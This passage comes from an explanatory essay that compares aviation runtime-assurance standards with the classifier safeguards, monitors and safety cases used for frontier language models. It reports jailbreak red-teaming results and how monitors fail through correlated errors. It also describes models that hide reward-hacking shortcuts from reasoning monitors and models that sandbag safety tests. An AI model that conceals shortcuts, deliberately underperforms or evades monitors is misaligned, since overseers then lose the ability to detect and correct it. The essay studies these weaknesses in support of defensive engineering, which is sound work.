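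A designer would also need the last two to calculate the benefit of a monitor. The network is an undemanding test of the method because its creators shrank each image to 8 by 16 pixels to make the network easier to analyse.

### Addition or substitute

For learned functions in aircraft, EASA treats architecture mainly as a supplement to evidence about the model. A monitor can fill some gaps in that evidence, but the developer must still do the learning assurance, and the monitor doesn't lower the assurance level. The common description of architectural credit therefore doesn't fit EASA's AI guidance well.

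EASA is more willing to accept a check as a substitute when the check is complete or the risk is low. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. For example, a tool that drafts test cases might need no qualification if engineers checked every one. A monitor that detects only some of an autopilot's errors does not provide full verification. When the risk is low, EASA also accepts flight termination systems for some drones. These systems limit where the drone can come down, whatever its controller does.

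The FAA has not committed to the runway study's approach, which requires evidence about the network's data, training and performance, and relies on other components to handle the errors that this evidence can't rule out. At level A this reliance is unavoidable for now, because nobody can yet credibly estimate how often the network will be wrong.

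## Language models guarded by classifiers, and proposals for assuring frontier AI

Aviation authorities don't yet let a monitor replace evidence about a learned component. No comparable rule binds the companies that sell large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents. These companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get past the training. Some companies have therefore added classifiers, usually smaller learned models, that read a conversation and stop it when they detect prohibited content. As in Simplex, a monitor checks a component that nobody can verify, and a switch can cut that component off, but here nobody can verify the monitor either.

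### How the classifiers work

The best-documented examples come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its engineers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited content, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model uses the list to generate examples of both kinds of content, and the engineers train classifiers on them. The first version had one classifier for users' requests and another for the model's replies. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

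The reply classifier read each reply without the request, so it could miss harmful replies that look harmless out of context. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the request first and then checks the reply against it while the model is still writing. This used 50% more compute than the old pair. To reduce compute, they screened all traffic with a lighter classifier and sent only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier.

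In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe. As a language model produces each token (a word or part of a word), it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by fixed weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combined the scores from both stages with nearly equal weights.

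### What the tests support

Anthropic paid people to attack each version by trying to get it to answer eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
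| Request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe plus exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system costs 3.5% as much to run as the older pair. During a month in which the classifiers scored real traffic without blocking it, the system would have refused about 0.05% of queries. That figure includes correct refusals, so the rate of false refusals is lower. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the older pair's original 0.38%, but their own rebuilt version of that pair refused only 0.073%, so most of the reduction in refusals came before the new design.

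The gain in protection is less certain. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed about four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance alone. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. That difference is harder to attribute to chance, although Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between rounds.

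The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got all eight questions answered at that level of detail. The two-stage system had passed the same test, but experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. Attacks also tend to make the model less useful. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The difference between those scores suggests that future attacks could damage the model's answers less.

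These figures can't serve as a failure rate the way a drone's can, because attackers, unlike gusts, adapt to the monitor and can share whatever works. One good jailbreak may succeed thousands of times in a week. As the simulated car showed, any monitor's effectiveness depends on the mix of dangerous situations it meets, and here the attackers choose that mix.

### The parts of F3269

ASTM F3269 names the parts that a guarded aircraft needs. Most of them have a counterpart around a language model:

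| Part in F3269 | Counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Language model | None that matters, since both lack design assurance |
| Input manager | Little or nothing | No second measurement exists against which to check a user's text |
| Predefined bounds | Written rules on prohibited content | Nobody can measure the distance to the boundary |
| Trigger threshold | Classifier score at which the reply stops | Engineers set it by how many refusals they will tolerate |
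| Safety monitor | Probe and exchange classifier | Both are learned |
| Switch | Ordinary code that blocks the reply | None, as the code is simple enough to assure |
| Recovery function | Refusing or stopping | Safe for a chatbot, but not always for an agent |

F3269's threshold follows from physics, since a drone that needs 62 metres to stop has to start braking at least 62 metres from the fence. Cunningham and colleagues instead set most of their thresholds so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. This controls the number of false alarms, but it doesn't show that a reply scoring just below the threshold is harmless.

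The system has a rough equivalent of stopping distance. It averages the probe's scores over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop a harmless reply, but this delays detection, and the user keeps any text that has already appeared. This usually does little harm because the first sentence of a dangerous answer is seldom enough to act on, but the safety margin is smaller if the dangerous part is short.

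Under F3269, the monitor needs the same assurance level that the guarded function would have needed. If that function could help someone with a weapon capable of killing thousands, this would presumably be the strictest level. A classifier, like any neural network, can't supply the evidence for that level, and its measured performance is far below what such a hazard would require. In a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. Combining it with a separate classifier worked better, but neither result applies to attacks that nobody has recorded.

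F3269 requires no evidence about the learned component but a great deal about its guard. For these safeguards, Anthropic instead has the same kind of evidence about both, mostly from tests and attacks.

### Stopping an agent halfway

Refusal is a good recovery function for a chatbot because it changes little in the world, although the user may have needed the answer.

An agent acts through software tools, so stopping it partway through a task can do damage, much as cutting a drone's motors in mid-air can. An agent moving a company's customer records to a new database might copy a batch of records, delete the originals and then update the links on the website. If a classifier wrongly halts the agent after the deletion, customers can't reach their accounts until someone repairs the links.

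Database engineers solved part of this problem decades ago with transactions, which group several steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent makes its changes inside a transaction, conventional software can undo them when the classifier intervenes. This rollback works as a recovery function because it is simple, engineers can test it thoroughly, and it doesn't depend on the model. It can't recall an email or a bank transfer, so the check on those actions has to come first, while doing nothing is still safe.

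The monitor must also cover every route by which the model can act. Wan and colleagues made this a condition of their guarantee for any planner. A classifier that reads conversations doesn't cover what a program does after the agent starts it, and an agent with the password to a payment account can bypass the software that approves payments. Engineers can close such routes with ordinary computer security, by giving the agent no passwords of its own and making every tool call pass through the monitor.

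If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers without the classifier. Architectural credit for an external safeguard therefore makes sense only while the developer controls access to the model.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

When one language model monitors another, engineers need to know how often both are wrong together, and researchers have begun to count.

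*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from a company called Writer agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Buying a monitor from another supplier is therefore weak evidence that its errors will be independent of those of the model it monitors.

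Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the grader's own company. This matters for Anthropic's system because its second-stage classifier is a retrained Claude model guarding another Claude model.

The most direct figures for current models come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked models to judge which of two responses was better and compared the verdicts with trusted labels. If n judges' errors have an average correlation ρ, the judges carry about as much information as

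n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten judges based on five small models had a correlation of about 0.21 and so were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were worth 1.4 independent judges.

The consequences for a monitor are large. If two models each err 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.64% of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, the formula for redundant networks gives

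0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 4.8%

The second model then removes about 40% of the first one's errors, when independence would have led an engineer to expect 92%.

The correlation between leading models' errors hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, as measured by the small models' errors. Hard questions can make independently written programs fail together, but something else makes strong models err together, and the experiment doesn't identify it. The effect also extends beyond language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. The study could not separate several possible causes, including shared training and unstated conventions in the grading.

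Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel's errors less correlated, but it can also make the majority vote less accurate. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small ones. A panel of eleven models of both kinds was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the vote of the three leading models alone. Diversity is most useful when the weaker model can only raise an alarm, because in a majority vote its mistakes can outweigh a better judgement.

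These studies tested exam questions and preferences, so they don't show how often classifiers miss the same dangerous request. Cunningham and colleagues come closer, because they used recorded attacks. The probe's scores were less correlated with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. The probe is by design the least independent part of the system, because it reads the activations of the model it guards, yet it adds more new information than a second conventional classifier would.

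That advantage has limits. The probe learned from labels produced by a larger classifier, so it may have inherited whatever that classifier missed. It is also fitted to one particular model. When Anthropic retrains the model, the activations change, so engineers have to check the probe again and probably retrain it, whereas a geofence does not need this after an autopilot upgrade.

### Training that hides the warning signs

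Some monitors read a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. This text can reveal that the model plans to take a shortcut, such as writing code that passes a test without doing the task. These monitors can catch the shortcut only if the reasoning mentions it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of making a model's training score also depend on what it writes in its reasoning. The estimate comes from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

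A monitor that read the reasoning perfectly could therefore have caught at most 89% of shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, such a monitor would have missed about four times as many at the end as at the start. An engineer who looked only at the reasoning would have seen 61% fewer suspicious words and might have concluded that the model had improved.

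This is one small run, but a comparison suggests that scoring the reasoning caused the drop in mentions of shortcuts. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a similar run that did not score the reasoning.

In the simulated car, training weakened the monitor only as a side effect, but here it acted directly on the evidence a monitor would use. Developers can avoid this by keeping the monitor's signal out of training, but then they lose a convenient source of training data. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, controls what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model does, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the relevant test didn't exist yet. A monitor of this kind may become less effective before anyone can measure the loss.

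### Minimising trust in the model

Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the shuttle templates, and John Rushby, who helped develop the argument about possibly perfect channels, have applied their approach to AI. Their paper *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) contrasts two ways of making an AI system safe. The "trustworthiness" perspective calls for evidence about the AI itself, as EASA's learning assurance does. The "dependability" perspective assumes that nobody can understand the AI well enough for this, so it calls for relying on the AI as little as possible and basing the safety argument on simpler components around it.

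They call a system assuredly guarded if its guard is assured and uses no AI, even for perception. An unmanned aircraft inside a geofence qualifies, and they cite the 2017 edition of F3269 as endorsing this approach. A system whose guard needs AI is unassuredly guarded, which includes every system protected by the classifier safeguards described here.

Bloomfield and Rushby see a use for such guards. Nuclear plants have a control system for normal running, a limitation system that corrects deviations from it, and an assured shutdown system. The limitation system is useful mainly because it makes emergency shutdowns rare. A learned guard can do the same job. Suppose an agent attempts an improper payment in one task in 1,000, and a classifier catches nine out of ten. A simple spending limit then has to deal with an improper payment in only one task in 10,000. This saves the company trouble,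 but the safety argument still relies on the spending limit.

A chatbot that answers questions about chemistry has no assured layer underneath, so any harmful answer the classifier misses reaches the user. Bloomfield and Rushby think general-purpose models should meet a higher standard than any single application, because they serve so many applications. They also find these models harder to assure, because the hazards depend on how people use them. They see the principles that Anthropic publishes and uses in training Claude as a possible general contract, but they would want an assured external guard to enforce it, and they doubt that anyone can build one without AI.

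They also argue that no feasible test can confirm that two diverse AI systems fail independently. That is right at the failure rates required of aircraft, but too pessimistic for today's language models, which share errors often enough for testers to count them. So far, those counts mostly confirm that independence is a bad assumption.

### Where harm has no measurable boundary

A fence has coordinates, but the harm in a piece of text often depends on who reads it and what they do next. A student and a poisoner might ask the same question about a toxic compound in exactly the same words. The inequality that Wan and colleagues proved for a monitor in fog applies here too. If the two cases look identical, then

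chance of answering the poisoner + chance of refusing the student ≥ 1

A classifier that refuses 99% of poisoners who ask this question must also refuse at least 99% of students who ask it. A more capable classifier can't do any better, because the text doesn't show whether a poisoner or a student is asking.

Knowing more about the user can help. A company could verify that someone works in a toxicology laboratory and show them answers that it withholds from others. Google's report lists "trusted access" among its safeguards. Such access moves part of the problem from the classifier to the identity check, which engineers understand better, but a verified user can still misuse an answer.

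The strongest objection to using F3269 as a model for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, is that the standard depends on a designer being able to define the bounds before the flight. Nobody knows how to define bounds for persuasion, dangerous knowledge or bad advice in a form that a simple instrument could check.

The objection is weaker when the model acts through a narrow channel. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, notes that a response that is harmless as advice can matter a great deal once it directly triggers a payment or changes a database. But engineers can also check a payment against definite rules. A company might let an agent pay only approved suppliers, up to €500 at a time and €2,000 a day. A few hundred lines of ordinary code could enforce this, and the company could lose at most €2,000 a day through that channel, whatever the model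 does and however often it retries.

The daily cap is essential because, with only the €500 limit, a thousand payments of €499 would cost the company €499,000. Together, the two limits let the company assure a maximum daily loss, but the check doesn't verify that invoices are genuine, so the agent could still pay a false bill for €400.

Other narrow actions allow similar checks, with different gaps:

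| Action | Check before it takes effect | Recovery | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a bill | Approved supplier, single and daily limits | Hold large payments for a day | A false invoice within the limits |
| Releasing new code | Automated tests, then release to 1% of servers | Restore the previous version if errors rise | A fault that causes no errors at first |
| Ordering material from a laboratory | Approved customer, comparison with a list of known hazards | Cancel before shipment | A hazard that nobody has listed |

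Zheng and colleagues recommend the same division of labour for vehicles and robots. A large model may interpret a scene or suggest a plan, but it should not control the machine directly. It should pass its results through an interface with stated assumptions and be able to output "unknown" instead of a guess. Other software then checks whatever engineers can specify formally.

Some AI outputs are hard to produce but easy to check. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a model that translates a written requirement into formal logic. An assured tool analyses the result and returns any errors to the model, which tries again until the result passes. How the model found the answer doesn't matter if the tool checks everything important, but if the checks are incomplete, repeated attempts make a bad answer more likely to pass. The tool may also be wrong about cases it wasn't designed for. For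 example, a simulator built for symmetrical aircraft could misjudge an asymmetrical one.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a more ambitious version of this idea, a framework called Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check.

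The drone's stopping distance is a small example of all three. The world model consists of the drone's speed, delays and braking power, the specification is that the drone must stay inside the fence, and the verifier is the calculation that gives 62 metres. When a heavy load took the drone over the fence, the error was in the world model, not in the calculation.

For an AI that gives medical advice or runs a company, the world model would have to include people. Supporters accept that the model would be imperfect, and the framework allows weaker and stronger versions of each part. AI may also make the work easier by writing proofs, which can be checked without trusting their author. But automated proof helps least with the hardest step, showing that the mathematical description matches the world. If human behaviour is described poorly, a proof based on that description gives no assurance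 about people.

The specification can also leave things out. Gopinath points out that a certificate covers only the properties somebody wrote down, and that a rule listing only forbidden behaviour permits a system that refuses every task. He therefore asks for two bounds:

required behaviour ⊆ what the system can do ⊆ permitted behaviour

where ⊆ means "is contained in". F3269 has only the right-hand bound, along with advice about false alarms. For a classifier, the left-hand bound would list legitimate questions that the system must be able to answer, which would stop developers from buying protection with refusals. Gopinath proves with the help of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that a hierarchy of components can satisfy an overall specification if each part meets its own. Building such a system would still require a proof that the software and its effects outside the computer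 match the model.

### Safety cases that combine arguments

Most developers can't produce a guarantee of this kind, so researchers have also proposed safety cases for frontier models, made up of claims and evidence like those UL 4600 expects for driverless vehicles. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four types of argument in 2024. The developer can argue that the model can't cause a catastrophe, that outside measures would prevent one, that the model behaves well even though it could do harm, or that a trusted AI adviser judges it safe.

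The first argument, inability, is the simplest. Google DeepMind researchers used it in 2025, when they argued that their models weren't capable enough to pursue hidden goals without being noticed, based on tests of stealth and of how well the models understood their own situation. This argument needs no monitor, but it stops holding as models improve. The developer then has to rely more on the other arguments, including the one about outside measures.

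In 2025 Clymer and another group, which included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, worked out an example of such an argument for safeguards against misuse. The developer measures how much effort attackers need to get past the safeguards, then estimates how many people would give up. Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to misuse a model, and 1% of them, or ten, would succeed if it had no safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes 30 hours and 95% of the people give up, the expected number of successes falls to one every two years.

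This makes much better use of the hours attackers spend than a failure rate per attempt does. But if the first person to succeed publishes the method, the others may need only a few minutes, and the estimate returns to ten. The argument therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices and blocks a published jailbreak. Clymer's group includes this monitoring in the case and updates the risk estimate while the model is in use.

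Combining arguments helps only if they don't fail together. A developer might claim both that a model lacks dangerous knowledge and that classifiers would block it anyway. If the same team wrote the test questions for both claims, one overlooked type of weapon would undermine both. A model that deliberately did badly in tests could make the first claim look true when it was false. Google's report has a section on this possibility in its tests for chemical and biological risks.

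### Credit under European and US rules

The clearest case of architectural credit for a frontier model is Claude Opus 4, whose developer, Anthropic, granted the credit itself. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would give significant help to people trying to make weapons, so it released the model in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, including classifiers. Those safeguards made the release acceptable under the company's own policy. Anthropic had also tested the model and trained it to refuse, so the architecture didn't replace all evidence about the learned component.

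The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they meet the AI Act, gives developers limited credit for safeguards around a model. Its 2025 chapter on safety and security lists filtering of inputs and outputs among the measures that can reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level, and it also mentions techniques that provide quantitative guarantees. Safeguards must withstand people who try to defeat them. But the Code has no assurance levels for classifiers, and a developer that installs one must still evaluate the model. The Code is closer to UL 4600 than to F3269, because the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

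US law is less specific. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether their safeguards are adequate. It lets a developer count a classifier as a safeguard, but doesn't specify how well the classifier must work or what other evidence it could replace. The US has no equivalent federal statute.
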